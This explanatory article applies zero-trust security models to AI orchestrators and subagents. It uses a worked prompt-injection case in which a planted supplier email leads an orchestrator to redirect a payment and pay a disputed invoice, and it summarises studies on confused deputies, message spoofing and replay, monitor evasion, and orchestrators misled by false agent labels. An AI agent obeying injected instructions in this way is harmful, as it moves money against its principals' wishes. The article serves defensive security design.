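# Zero-trust security applied to instructions passed between AI agents

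## What zero trust is and how one AI agent instructs another

Zero trust is a computer security model in which a system never accepts a request merely because of where it comes from. Before anyone can read a file or send a payment, for example, the system establishes who is asking, decides whether they may do it, and grants only the rights the task requires. Security engineers developed the model for people and devices on company networks. Companies now also run AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses the actions, and some of these agents assign work to other agents in ordinary English. A security model built around requests to open a database may not work for a request written as a paragraph of prose.

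### The perimeter model

The older approach was to defend a perimeter. A company put a firewall, which filters network traffic, between its internal network and the internet, and treated everything inside as safe. Ward and Beyer (2014), in *BeyondCorp*, repeat the usual comparison with a medieval castle, which has thick walls, a moat and one guarded gate. Anyone who gets through the gate can go anywhere inside. This was adequate while every employee worked in a company building on a company computer. Then people began to work from home and on their phones, and companies moved applications to cloud providers, so much of what needed protection was no longer inside the perimeter.

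The worse weakness is that an intruder who has taken over one machine inside the perimeter can try to take over others, which security engineers call lateral movement. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, name it as one of the biggest challenges for US federal agencies. A firewall at the edge of a network inspects traffic entering or leaving, so it is much less use against an attacker who is already inside.

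In late 2009, attackers stole intellectual property from Google in a campaign that became known as Operation Aurora. Ellis (2019), in *9 Years After*, counts at least 20 targeted organizations, and CIO Dive, a trade publication, puts the figure above 30. The attackers used a flaw in Internet Explorer that had no known fix, along with deceptive emails to chosen people, and then extended their access until they could browse freely through their victims' trade secrets. Walker (2022), Google's president of global affairs, later described the security of that time as "crunchy on the outside, chewy in the middle".

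### NIST's definition and the seven tenets

Criticism of the perimeter is older than Aurora. In 2004, the Jericho Forum, a group that argued against relying on network boundaries, publicized the idea of limiting location-based trust. Rose and colleagues credit John Kindervag, then an analyst at the research firm Forrester, with the name "zero trust". The text by Rose and colleagues, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in August 2020 as Special Publication 800-207, has become a common reference. NIST wrote it with federal agencies in mind, though other organizations may use it voluntarily, and later worked with 24 collaborators on a practical guide to building such systems.

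Rose and colleagues define zero trust as a collection of concepts for reducing uncertainty when a system enforces "accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network that its owner regards as compromised. "Least privilege" means that the requester gets only the rights the job needs, such as permission to read a record but not to delete it. "Per-request" means that the system decides on each access separately, instead of letting one successful login open everything behind it. Regarding the network as compromised means assuming that an attacker is already on it. Rose and colleagues accept that no system can eliminate the uncertainty.

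They then set out seven tenets, which in brief are these:

1. Every data source and every computing service counts as a resource.
2. The enterprise secures all communication, inside its own network as much as outside it.
3. A requester gets access to an individual resource for one session, with the least privileges that will complete the task. Access to one resource does not automatically bring access to another.
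4. A dynamic policy decides who gets access. It considers the identity of the requester and the state of the requesting device, and it may also consider past behaviour or circumstances such as the time of day.
5. The enterprise monitors the integrity and security of all its assets and trusts none of them inherently.
6. Authentication (establishing who is asking) and authorization (deciding what that party may do) come before access, and the enterprise may repeat both while the session lasts.
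7. The enterprise collects as much information as it can about its devices, networks and traffic, and uses it to improve its security.

Rose and colleagues present the tenets as an ideal that a given organization may not fully reach. The third tenet is also looser than the definition. The definition calls for a decision on each request, but the tenet allows access by the session and accepts that the system may have evaluated the requester only "sometime recently". The difference hardly matters for a person who looks up a colleague's phone number, but it matters more for software that sends many different requests within one session, as an AI agent may. The model covers such software because Rose and colleagues call a requester a "subject", a term that includes applications and other non-human entities as well as people.

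### Where the decision happens

Two components carry out the tenets. The policy decision point decides whether to allow a request. The policy enforcement point sits between the requester and the resource and allows or blocks the request according to that decision. Rose and colleagues divide the decision point into a policy engine, which makes and logs the decision, and a policy administrator, which acts on it by opening or closing the connection.

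When an employee's laptop needs the human resources database, for example, software on the laptop sends the request to the policy administrator, which forwards it to the policy engine. The engine checks the request against what the enterprise knows about the employee and the laptop, the database's requirements, and any reports of current threats. If the engine approves, the administrator sets up a channel between the laptop and a gateway directly in front of the database, and encrypted data begins to flow. The administrator closes the channel when the work is finished, or earlier if necessary, such as when the employee fails to reauthenticate when required.

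Rose and colleagues call the area behind every enforcement point an implicit trust zone, where the system trusts everything to at least the level of the last checkpoint. They compare it to an airport terminal, where passengers who have passed security screening mingle with aircraft crew and airport staff, and everyone counts as trusted. An enforcement point cannot apply policy to traffic that has already passed it, just as the screening cannot apply further rules to passengers who have gone through. Designers who follow the model therefore make the zone as small as they can by moving the enforcement point closer to the resource. In the airport, this would mean another check at the door of each aircraft.

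### BeyondCorp

Google responded to Aurora with an internal programme called BeyondCorp, an approach the industry also came to call zero trust (Tishbi, Goel and McWilliams, 2019, *How Google adopted BeyondCorp*). Google put its internal applications on the public internet and stopped granting access because a connection came from its own offices. It keeps an inventory of the devices it manages and links each device to its entry through an identifier, usually a cryptographic certificate. A program called the Trust Inferer uses this inventory, which draws on more than 15 data sources, to place each device in a trust tier (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016, *BeyondCorp*). Every resource has a minimum tier. A laptop missing some minor software updates drops to a middle tier and loses certain applications, one missing a critical update may reach only the services that can repair it, and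 a stolen laptop can lose all access. Employees' requests to internal web applications must pass through an access proxy, a server that enforces these restrictions.

Ward and Beyer describe what happens when an engineer opens Google's code-review tool. The laptop presents its certificate to the access proxy. The proxy cannot yet identify the engineer, so it redirects the browser to a sign-in service, which verifies two kinds of credential and issues a token. The Access Control Engine then checks that the engineer belongs to the engineering group, that the laptop is a managed device in good standing, and that both have sufficient trust levels. It repeats these checks on every request and denies any request that fails one. Rules differ between applications. In another of Ward and Beyer's examples, Google can restrict a finance application to employees in the finance operations group who use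 managed non-engineering devices. Google later applied related ideas to traffic between its own software services, where no employee makes the request.

Under zero trust, a system can still trust a requester, but not because the requester is in the right place. The usual slogan, "never trust, always verify", is easy to misread as a call for general suspicion, but BeyondCorp's designers had this narrower aim. *BeyondCorp Part III* (Cittadini, Spear and colleagues, 2016) says one goal was to replace trust in the network with "an appropriate level of trust in the device". Osborn and colleagues give the example of a catering company whose delivery crew needs the address of a wedding. A low tier of access is enough for that, and the crew doesn't need the billing system, so the company can set the limit there without suspecting the crew of anything. Such a system may approve nearly every request,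 as long as it has evidence for each approval beyond the requester's position.

### Orchestrators, subagents and prompt injection

An orchestrator is an AI agent that divides a task into parts and instructs other agents, called subagents, to do them. Each subagent acts through its own tools, such as a search engine or an accounting system. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses this arrangement in its Research system, where a lead agent coordinates the work and delegates to specialized subagents that run in parallel.

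One agent instructs another in ordinary text. In Anthropic's account, which Willison quotes on his weblog, the lead agent splits a query into smaller jobs and writes a description of each one for the subagent that will do it. The description should tell the subagent what to achieve, what form its answer should take, which tools and sources to use, and where its task ends. Teaching slides from UT Austin call such a message a "four-field contract", which slightly overstates how binding it is. A payments program can be built so that it cannot send more than a fixed sum, but a boundary in a written instruction holds only as far as the model reading it complies. Anthropic's early agents started 50 subagents for simple queries and searched the web endlessly for sources that did not exist. The engineers corrected them mainly by rewriting the prompts, the text that steers each agent.

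Subagents often start with a fresh context containing only the files and constraints relevant to their own part of the work. The UT Austin slides recommend this because it keeps old material from competing for the model's attention. But the subagent then has only the orchestrator's account of what the user wanted. If the orchestrator omits or changes a condition, the subagent may have nothing to check the instruction against.

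Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads that the agent follows as an instruction. It works because a language model takes in its operator's rules, the user's request and the contents of any document it has opened as one sequence of text. Developers can label the parts and train the model to obey some and treat others only as information, but the model still has to tell them apart by interpretation and can get this wrong. An attacker with no account on a company's systems can still send the company an email. If the orchestrator reads that mailbox, the attacker's words enter the same sequence as the user's request.

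An orchestrator that follows the planted text has been hijacked. Its instructions now serve an attacker, although its identity and credentials are still genuine. The damage can also spread further than it would from a hijacked subagent, which can misuse only its own tools. An orchestrator can try to direct the tools of every subagent under it, including subagents that never opened the email.

### An example: the October invoices

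Suppose a finance manager asks an orchestrator to pay the October invoices that match a purchase order and that nobody has disputed. The orchestrator can check the first condition by comparing the invoices with the purchase orders, which record what the company agreed to buy. Checking the second is harder because people at this company raise disputes by email, in their own words, so the orchestrator has to read their messages. It then passes the approved invoices to a payments subagent, which pays them through the company's payments software.

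One of the emails, apparently an ordinary message from a supplier, contains text that an attacker has written for an AI reader. According to this text, a supplier has moved to a new bank and expects payment there, and invoice 1187 is ready to pay. The orchestrator follows it, and the payments subagent receives two instructions:

- Instruction A: change the bank account on file for a supplier, and pay that supplier at the new account.
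- Instruction B: pay invoice 1187, for $18,400, to another supplier, which is on the company's list.

The new account in Instruction A belongs to the attacker. Instruction B looks more routine. The supplier is a real business the company regularly deals with, the payment would go to the account already on file, and the invoice dates from October and matches a purchase order. But one of the manager's colleagues disputes the invoice in an email thread, so it is one of the invoices the manager asked the orchestrator not to pay.

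The payments subagent has not received the poisoned email or the thread about the dispute, and it has the manager's original request only if the orchestrator passed it on. Both instructions come from the real orchestrator, through the usual channel, in the same plain English as the instructions to pay the other October invoices.

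## What counts as the requester, the resource and the request between agents

An employee who opens a database makes one access request, in which the employee is the subject and the database is the resource. When the orchestrator tells the payments subagent to pay invoice 1187, there are two requests. The subagent is the resource in the first, when it receives the instruction, and the subject in the second, when it tries to make the payment.

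### One instruction, two access requests

In the delegation request, the orchestrator is the subject and the payments subagent is the resource, because the orchestrator is requesting the use of the subagent's abilities. The request is the instruction itself, written in English. In the tool request, the subagent is the subject and the payments software is the resource. The request is a structured call, perhaps to a function named "pay" with the supplier, account and amount filled in. The model inside the subagent produces this call by interpreting the English instruction, so the call isn't guaranteed to match the instruction.

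Suppose the company checks only the delegation request, confirming that the real orchestrator is calling and that it may use the payments subagent. After that check, only the subagent's own rights limit what can be done. If the subagent can change suppliers' bank details, any agent that may call it can get them changed, even if nobody at the company meant to allow this. The payments software sits in an implicit trust zone whose only checkpoint is at the subagent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a system called SAGA that avoids this problem by separating permission to contact an agent from authorization of the requests that follow.

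Checking only the tool request leaves the opposite gap. The payments software receives a valid credential from the payments subagent for an operation the subagent may perform, but no information about who prompted the operation. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a case much like the October invoices. A user authorizes an orchestrator to summarize invoices from an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance subagent but omits that the user granted only read access. The subagent presents a valid credential, and the tool makes the payment. The service at the end of the chain can authenticate its caller, but it cannot determine that an email made the orchestrator exceed what the user allowed.

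The finance subagent here is a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate rights for someone who lacks them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the trick depends on the receiving agent treating the upstream request as authorized. *EAIR* (2026) tests for this weakness. An employee with few privileges asks a harmless question of an assistant that can search only a public directory, and the assistant has to delegate to a specialist agent that can read whole personnel, finance or security records. The test judges disclosures by the rights of the employee who asked, since none would count as a violation under the specialist's rights.

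A company that checks both requests still has to connect them. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) examines chains of agents that communicate through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for messages between agents. At each step the intermediary makes a new request as the direct caller, so authenticating it does not establish what the agent before it was entitled to ask. Proof of the earlier agent's authority is not enough either, because valid proof can accompany a request that is not genuine. Red Hat's *Zero Trust for autonomous agentic AI systems* (2026) describes the problem for a client that authenticates to an agent platform, which authenticates separately to a tool. The client's business depends on both, but nobody has established trust between the client and the tool.

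### BeyondProd and the end-user context ticket

Google had to solve a version of this problem for ordinary software, because its applications consist of many small programs, called microservices, that call one another across the network. BeyondProd extends BeyondCorp's approach from employees' devices to these programs. According to *BeyondProd* (Baker, 2020), trust in a service should depend on its identity and the provenance of its code (where the code came from and what checks it passed), not on its location in the network. This is the closest precedent for agents, because a microservice in the middle of a chain is a resource to the program that calls it and a subject to the program it calls next.

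Google's documentation, last updated in May 2024, sets out what happens when a user asks for their own data:

1. The request reaches the Google Front End, which handles connections from the internet.
2. The Google Front End terminates the user's encrypted connection and forwards the request to the application's frontend. It uses ALTS, the system through which Google's services authenticate one another and encrypt their traffic.
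3. The application frontend authenticates the user through a central service. If this succeeds, it receives an end-user context ticket, a short-lived cryptographic credential that attests to the user's identity.
4. The frontend calls the storage backend and forwards the ticket with the call.
5. The backend checks four conditions and denies the request if any of them fails.
6. If all four hold, the backend returns the data to the frontend, which serves it to the user.

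The four conditions are:

- The frontend has authenticated with a valid certificate that nobody has revoked. This also implies that it runs on a trusted machine and that its code passed Google's checks before deployment.
- The frontend may call this backend and may present end-user context tickets.
- The ticket is valid.
- The user named in the ticket may access the requested data.

A frontend with a valid certificate therefore cannot fetch a user's data unless it also holds that user's ticket. In a longer chain, every service checks the calls it receives and forwards the ticket on the calls it makes.

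If the company copied this design, the payments software would receive the subagent's identity and a ticket naming the finance manager. Instruction A would pass only if the company lets the manager change suppliers' bank details herself. Instruction B would pass because she may pay a listed supplier at the account on file. The ticket identifies her but does not record what she asked for. A delegation token can limit what an agent may do in her name, but someone still has to choose limits that exclude the disputed invoice.

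### Fixed code and typed interfaces

BeyondProd's certificates are also more informative than an agent's would be. Before Google deploys a service, an automatic check called Binary Authorization for Borg verifies, among other things, that a second engineer reviewed the code and that dedicated infrastructure built the program. To change a service after deployment, Google builds and deploys a new container rather than altering the existing one. A valid certificate is therefore good evidence to a backend that the caller will do what the reviewed code does.

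The company can also give its orchestrator a certificate and keep the model version, standing prompt and surrounding code unchanged. But the orchestrator's next action also depends on the text it has read since it started, and the attacker wrote some of that text. After reading the poisoned email, the orchestrator still runs the same software. Red Hat proposes that downstream agents and tools prove they are running in a trusted state before handling a request. This is a sensible precaution against someone replacing the program, but requiring the same proof from the orchestrator would not show that it had read the poisoned email.

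Microservices also have typed interfaces, meaning a fixed set of operations, each with named fields for particular kinds of data. NIST's *ZTA Model for Access Control in Cloud-Native Applications in Multi-Location Environments* (2023), which applies zero trust to calls between services, gives an example of a rule that such interfaces allow. Service 1 may call Service 2 only on port 443, with GET (the web's command for reading something), and on the path "/public". A sidecar, a small proxy that runs beside each service, can enforce this rule without understanding the business because the command and the path are always in the same places in the request.

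An instruction in English has no such fixed fields. "List the invoices you have paid" and "pay invoice 1187 and update the supplier's bank details" are sent to the same address in the same format, so a rule that lets the orchestrator message the payments subagent permits both. The NIST document mentions tools that validate the meaning of a request, but leaves such policies out of scope. The company could replace free text with a form that has fields for the invoice number and the amount, which is probably worth doing for payments. A form would be a poor fit for a research subagent whose task can't be reduced to fields. The tool request, by contrast, already has typed fields, which matters a good deal when deciding where to put the check.

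### The seven tenets between agents

The tenets of Rose and colleagues transfer unevenly:

| Tenet | Counterpart between agents | Carries over? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Every data source and service is a resource | Subagents, their tools and the data they read are all resources | Fully | An orchestrator calls a subagent much as a program calls any other service |
| 2. Secure all communication | Encrypt and authenticate messages between agents, including those inside the company | Fully | Encryption works the same whatever the message contains |
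| 3. Grant access by the session, with least privilege | Decide on each instruction and each tool call, and grant only the rights the task needs | Partly | A tool call names its operation, but a task in prose does not list the rights it requires |
| 4. Decide by dynamic policy | Consider the agent, the user it acts for and circumstances such as a new payee | Partly | Software can check identities and amounts, but has no dependable way to assess how the text an agent has read will affect it |
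| 5. Monitor the integrity of all assets | Verify each agent's model, prompt, code and tools | Partly | A hijacked orchestrator can pass, because its software has not changed |
| 6. Authenticate and authorize before access | Hold each instruction and tool call until the checks finish | Fully | The tenet concerns timing, and software can pause a message as easily as a connection |
| 7. Collect information and use it to improve security | Log instructions, tool calls and the material that agents read | Fully | All of these already exist as text or structured data |

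None of the tenets fails outright, partly because NIST wrote them in general terms. Tenets 3, 4 and 5 only partly carry over, because each requires knowing the requester's intent or condition. A company can establish both fairly well for a managed laptop or a reviewed microservice.

Ideally, services would authenticate to each other on every request, but NIST considers this too disruptive to response times, so it accepts authentication at the start of each connection and keeps connections short, in some configurations 15 to 30 minutes. A reviewed service is unlikely to become malicious in that time, but an orchestrator can open an email containing malicious instructions at any moment. More frequent authentication would not help, because the orchestrator's credentials would still be genuine. For agents, effort is better spent on authorizing each request.

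### Where the enforcement point should sit

The company could put its check in the receiving model, in a gateway between the two agents, or in front of each tool. In its 2023 document, NIST says an enforcement mechanism should be impossible to bypass, verifiable, and independent of the application's code. These requirements closely resemble the computer scientist Anderson's criteria for a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every access to a resource. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) applies Anderson's criteria to agents.

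The easiest option is to tell the payments subagent, in its prompt, to refuse suspicious instructions. This check is not independent, because the model that reads the attacker's text also decides whether to obey it. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tested how models handle forged claims of this sort. Some models identified a claim as forged in their output but made the tool call anyway. In a fully logged re-run, this happened within a single response in 25 of 509 executions. That is not an overall failure rate, because it excludes calls where the model's output expressed no doubt. Other models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, stopped once they detected the forgery. No prompt-based defence worked on all the models tested, so a company that relied on one would have to retest it whenever it changed models.

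A gateway running outside both agents can reliably enforce rules about which agent may call which, and can attach the user's identity to each message. Judging the content is harder because it requires interpreting prose. *AEP* (2026), which proposes a communication protocol of that name, tested a small screening model called Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B on messages entering and leaving agents under A2A and a second arrangement called Broadcast, with thresholds that allowed at most 1% false alarms on calibration data. The attackers' injected text still got into the downstream work 100% of the time under both arrangements. Under the AEP protocol, the rate was 0% for coding and everyday-service tasks and 2.9% for research tasks.

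The screening model was very small and had no safety policy written for the tasks, so the result is better evidence about off-the-shelf screening than about gateways in general. The low figures for AEP also come from its designers. A larger screening model might well do better, but size alone does not remove a problem that *Ring-0 by Default* identifies: a language-model monitor sits outside the agent, but its input still contains the text of the action it is judging.

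By the time a request reaches the tool, it is a typed call, so ordinary code can apply rules such as "The payments subagent may not change bank details" and "a person must approve any payment above $10,000" without interpreting English. Checking the call just before it reaches the tool also follows NIST's advice to move enforcement as close to the resource as possible. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) puts an enforcement point in front of every protected tool and has a deterministic program, outside any language model, decide whether to allow each call. If the program denies a call, the call does not happen, regardless of the model's output.

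Such a check can still miss problems earlier in the delegation chain if it covers only the immediate caller. Khan and Syed define *D* as the operations an agent may perform under its delegation and *E* as those it may perform at this moment, and require that *E* ⊆ *D*. Current conditions can therefore reduce an agent's delegated rights but not add to them. In their worked example, a user delegates to agent A, A to B, and B to C, which may read and write a protected resource. A report then arrives that A's security has deteriorated. A check of C's identity and permissions alone would still allow C to write. Their decision program also uses trusted records of the delegation path, and under the example's policy it limits C to reading. Khan and Syed work through such cases on paper, report no measurements, and assume that some other system has detected the problem at A.

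The other weakness is that an agent may be able to bypass the checkpoint. *Kairos* (2026) notes that monitors at the layer that dispatches tool calls cover only the actions an agent declares. An agent that can run code might declare "run this script", and the script might then contact the payments software directly. Kairos instead isolates the agent so that every outside effect has to pass through the monitor. The monitor can hold an effect while the agent continues with a stand-in result, then release or refuse it later. That would suit the October invoices, since few suppliers need to be paid immediately and the company could inspect the whole batch before any payment went out.

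The check that can stop a payment therefore belongs in front of the payments software, and the company has to close any other route to that software. A gateway between the agents is also worth adding, because it can stop the wrong agent from reaching the subagent and can pass the manager's identity to the later check. The subagent's caution may catch some attacks, but the company shouldn't count it as enforcement. A simple rule at the tool then stops Instruction A but not Instruction B, which becomes a call of the same form as those for the other October invoices. The email thread about the dispute isn't available at any of the three locations.

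### Where current designs put it

Vendors have begun to put checks in front of tools. *guardscope* (2026) lists several products, including Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which makes a deterministic policy decision on every tool call, and Agent 365, which sends calls to registered tool servers through a gateway. Three broader designs for zero trust between agents make different choices, but all are proposals or guidance, and none includes a test of how many attacks get through.

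Red Hat places enforcement in the orchestrator platform, the software that coordinates the agents and their tool calls. The platform validates each incoming token and exchanges it for a narrower one before the next call. External systems manage identity and policy, so in Red Hat's words the orchestrator "becomes the enforcement point, but not the policy authority". This matches NIST's separation of enforcement from decision, and is sound as long as the enforcing code is separate from the orchestrator's model. If the model could reach a tool another way, such as by using one of the broadly shared tokens that Red Hat finds in current deployments, it could avoid the check. Red Hat has published working code but presents the design as technology under development.

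*Secure multi-agent orchestration*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), recommends grouping agents into trust zones by role, capability and risk, with network and application controls on the paths between zones. It also describes access rules at the tool layer, but only at the fourth of its five maturity levels, one level after message signing. That order seems wrong for a company whose agents make payments, because Instructions A and B would both carry genuine signatures. A trust zone also has the same weakness as a traditional security perimeter if the agents inside it accept one another's instructions without further checks. AWS warns against putting every agent in a single zone, and the same reasoning favours small zones.

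*Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a survey that proposes the most centralized design, illustrated with a self-driving car. One model interprets the cameras and has no access to the steering, other models plan the route, and every message between models passes through a gateway deployed on a large model in the cloud. Models in the cloud also serve as the policy engine. If a model's reading of the messages influences the policy engine's decisions, text injected into a message could influence them too, which is the problem *Ring-0 by Default* describes. The survey also has the sender encrypt each message with the sender's own public key, so as written, the receiver could not decrypt it. Liu and colleagues call the framework a vision and do not report having built it.

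## What authenticating the sender proves

Authenticating an agent means establishing that it is the agent it claims to be, using evidence an impostor could not produce. Every later check depends on this. For example, a rule about what the payments subagent may do is useless if another program can pose as it.

When the payments subagent accepts a message as "really from the orchestrator", that can mean any of four things, and each needs its own proof:

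- The message came from a particular running program, such as the copy of the orchestrator that the company started this morning.
- That program runs a particular model with a particular configuration, including its system prompt (the standing instructions its developers wrote).
- The program is acting for a particular person, here the finance manager.
- Nobody has altered the message since the program sent it, and the message is fresh, meaning that it isn't a recording of an earlier one.

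A delegation token usually proves the third claim, but it also carries rights and so belongs with authorization. The other three claims concern identity and integrity, and many systems prove them badly. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP01 Implement strong authentication for agent identities* warns about shared API keys, which work like a common password. If eleven agents use the same key, it shows only that the caller is one of the eleven. The guidance also warns about one-way TLS. TLS is the standard encryption for web connections, and in its one-way form only the server presents a certificate, so the connection doesn't identify the caller. AWS recommends a cryptographic identity for both sides of every call.

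SPIFFE is a framework commonly used to issue cryptographic identities to workloads, the engineering term for running programs. SPIRE, which implements SPIFFE, attests each workload before issuing it a certificate, checking facts such as the machine and container it runs in. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), lists the pair as one way to identify and authenticate agents. Attestation establishes the first claim well, but it supports the second only as far as the attested facts include the model and its prompt.

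### Spoofed, altered and replayed messages

The *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (OWASP, 2025), a list of security risks that the nonprofit compiled with help from more than 100 contributors, includes insecure inter-agent communication as its seventh entry, ASI07. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by a co-lead of the list, describes this risk as messages that an attacker can spoof, alter or replay.

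An attacker can spoof a message by sending it under the orchestrator's name, or wait for a genuine instruction and alter it, for example by changing the account number. Replaying a message takes even less skill. The attacker records a genuine instruction to pay invoice 1102 and sends the same bytes again a week later, and the supplier gets paid twice.

Sotiropoulos also gives an example in which the impostor receives messages. Under A2A, agents find one another through published descriptions of their names and skills. An attacker copies one of these descriptions and uses it to register a fake agent. Other agents then send the fake agent their coordination messages, which the attacker can read or change. The orchestrator therefore needs to authenticate the payments subagent as much as the subagent needs to authenticate the orchestrator.

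### A signed message, step by step

The standard remedy is a digital signature, along with some means of recognizing old messages. Velida, in *Preventing Insecure Inter-Agent Communication in AI Agents*, works through OWASP's guidelines for ASI07 with sample code for a health-data application. Applied to the October invoices, a sound version would run as follows:

1. The company's identity system confirms that the program is the orchestrator and gives it a pair of keys. The private key stays in a key-management service, and the payments subagent's software gets the public key.
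2. The orchestrator's model writes "pay invoice 1102". Ordinary code around the model adds the sender, the intended recipient, the time and a nonce, which is a random value used only once.
3. The code computes a hash of all this, a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes, and the key service signs the hash with the private key.
4. The code sends the message with the signature attached.
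5. Code in front of the payments subagent's model verifies the signature with the orchestrator's public key, and rejects the message if verification fails.
6. The same code confirms that the message names this subagent as recipient, that the timestamp is recent and that it has not seen the nonce before. It then records the nonce.
7. Only now does the model read the instruction.

The signature stops spoofing, because the attacker doesn't have the private key. It also stops tampering, because an altered message no longer matches the signed hash. The nonce stops replay, which the signature can't do because an exact copy of a signed message still has a valid signature. The timestamp is mostly a convenience that saves the subagent's software from having to remember every nonce forever. Velida's code rejects messages older than five minutes and keeps nonces for ten. Velida points out that replays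 can get through while the nonce store is down.

The signature has to cover the nonce and timestamp as well as the text, which is easy to get wrong. In Velida's published code, the signature covers only the hashes of the payload and the conversation's context. An attacker could give an old message a new nonce and the current time, and the signature would still verify. The code stores a fingerprint of each message that could expose the copy, but it never looks the fingerprint up.

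### Messages held in queues

TLS already prevents anyone from altering traffic in transit, which makes all this nearly unnecessary when one agent calls another directly. AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP01 Encrypt and sign inter-agent messages* describes transport encryption with authentication as typically sufficient for direct communication between agents in the same trust zone.

TLS protects messages only while they travel over a connection, and many companies put a queue between agents so that payment instructions can wait until the subagent is free. The orchestrator then has one encrypted connection to the queue, and the subagent has another. Both connections can be secure while someone with write access to the queue changes a waiting message or adds a new one. The subagent's connection proves that the message came from the queue, but not that the orchestrator wrote it.

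AWS recommends encrypting the queue's storage, but this mainly keeps outsiders from reading the messages. A program with permission to add messages can still add a false one, and the queue will encrypt it along with the rest. A signature stays with the message through any number of intermediate services, and the subagent's software can verify it just before acting. AWS's maturity scale places encrypted queues one level before signing, so a company following the scale can still be unable to tell who wrote a queued instruction.

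AWS also recommends separate signing keys for each trust zone, which limits the damage if someone steals one. But if all the agents in a zone share a key, the signature proves only that one of them sent the message. If a payments subagent should take instructions only from the orchestrator, the orchestrator needs its own key. The time limit also has to allow for the longest normal wait in the queue, because a five-minute limit would reject a genuine instruction that had waited an hour. The company has to store nonces for at least as long as that wait.

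### Why the hijacked orchestrator passes

Suppose the company has done all of this correctly. The orchestrator's model reads the poisoned email and writes Instruction A. The code around it adds the time and a nonce, and the key service signs the result because it automatically signs whatever the model writes. Every check at the payments subagent succeeds, and the same happens with Instruction B.

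The checks correctly confirmed all four claims about the message, but the attacker's influence came before there was a message to sign. Velida makes the same point about a compromised agent that returns manipulated health records, which pass signature checks because the agent did send them. Investigators can still use the signature afterwards to show that the bad instruction came from the orchestrator and that the payments subagent didn't invent it.

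In OWASP's list, the hijacking itself is a different risk, ASI01 (agent goal hijack). Sotiropoulos illustrates it with EchoLeak, an attack in which text hidden in an email caused Microsoft's Copilot assistant to leak data using the victim's permissions. Sotiropoulos comments that zero trust "still matters but alone is not enough".

Even ASI07 requires more than signatures. Sotiropoulos's overview lists a lack of "semantic validation" among its causes, meaning a failure to check what a message says as well as who sent it. Microsoft summarizes the category as "weak authentication or integrity checks", and a company working from that summary could sign every message and think it had dealt with the risk. The guidelines Velida quotes also call for checks for "hidden or modified natural-language instructions", which are much harder than verifying a signature.

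### Whether an agent can pass a health check

A defender of the analogy could reasonably reply that BeyondCorp checks a laptop's condition as well as its identity, so perhaps the company could check the orchestrator's condition in the same way.

A trusted component can check part of the orchestrator by hashing the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and the system prompt, then comparing the results with the approved values. This would detect a swapped model or an edited prompt. It works because the company knows the right values in advance, just as Google knows which updates a laptop should have.

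After the orchestrator reads forty emails about October's invoices, its context is a document that has never existed before, so software can hash it but has no correct value to compare the hash with. The company can't approve the context in advance either, because it uses the orchestrator to read emails that nobody has gone through yet. A scanner can miss injected text, and it can't confirm that the agent is in a known good state.

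An agent is in a known state only when it starts, before it has read anything, so it makes sense to restart the orchestrator between jobs. This prevents October's poisoned email from affecting November's payments, unless the orchestrator saved the text to long-term memory. Restarting doesn't help within a job, because the orchestrator must open the mailbox to find the disputed invoices and has therefore left its known state before it sends the first instruction.

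A cruder signal may be more practical. Booth and colleagues propose tracking where an agent's prompts and input data came from, so that policy can account for it. The company could mark the orchestrator as exposed once it has opened mail from outside, and refuse any change to bank details that an exposed orchestrator requests. That would stop Instruction A, but it wouldn't distinguish Instruction B from the legitimate payments, because every October payment instruction comes from an exposed orchestrator.

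### Identity labels that a model reads

So far, ordinary code has done the verifying. In many agent systems, the model also sees identity labels as text. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, September 2026) tested what orchestrators do with these labels.

Each of the study's 1,890 tasks gives an orchestrator a job containing a trap, such as a web page with injected instructions or a disk-cleaning script that deletes too much. The orchestrator has four subagents and can change files only through them. One subagent has a secret risky goal, such as carrying out the attack, and the other three serve the user. The orchestrator may see a label for each subagent, true or false, which can give its model, its tier (frontier or cheaper) or whether it belongs to the orchestrator's own model family. Mao and colleagues tested eight orchestrators, two from each of four families: GPT-5.6-Sol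 and GPT-5.6-Luna, Kimi-K3 and Kimi-K2.6, GLM-5.2 and GLM-4.7, and Minimax-M3 and Minimax-M2.5. All eight ran in OpenCode, a harness (the software that connects a model to its tools), and some also ran in two others, OpenClaw and Pi. The tests produced 27,826 valid runs.

The orchestrators in OpenCode obtained the risky subagent's response in 25.9% of tasks with true family labels and in 74.6% with the labels reversed. The share of tasks in which the risky response governed the action rose less, from 18.1% to 25.3%. False labels seem to have a large effect on which subagent an orchestrator asks and a modest effect on what it does. Across all 16 combinations of orchestrator and harness, when another subagent contradicted the risky response, the orchestrator still acted on it an average of 72.0% of the time.

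The jump from 25.9% to 74.6% probably overstates the effect of the label. In the paper's worked examples, the models behind the subagents change along with the label, so some of the difference may come from the models. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored the runs, though it agreed fairly well with human experts on a sample of 96.

For zero trust, the most relevant test is one in which Mao and colleagues attested the labels, so that the orchestrator had proof they were genuine. They ran it only with Minimax-M3. The score for harm at the end of a run got worse in all three harnesses:

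| Harness | Ordinary labels | Attested labels | Hidden labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 17.6 | 24.1 | 18.1 |
| Pi | 20.6 | 23.4 | 22.1 |
| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 16.9 | 14.4 |

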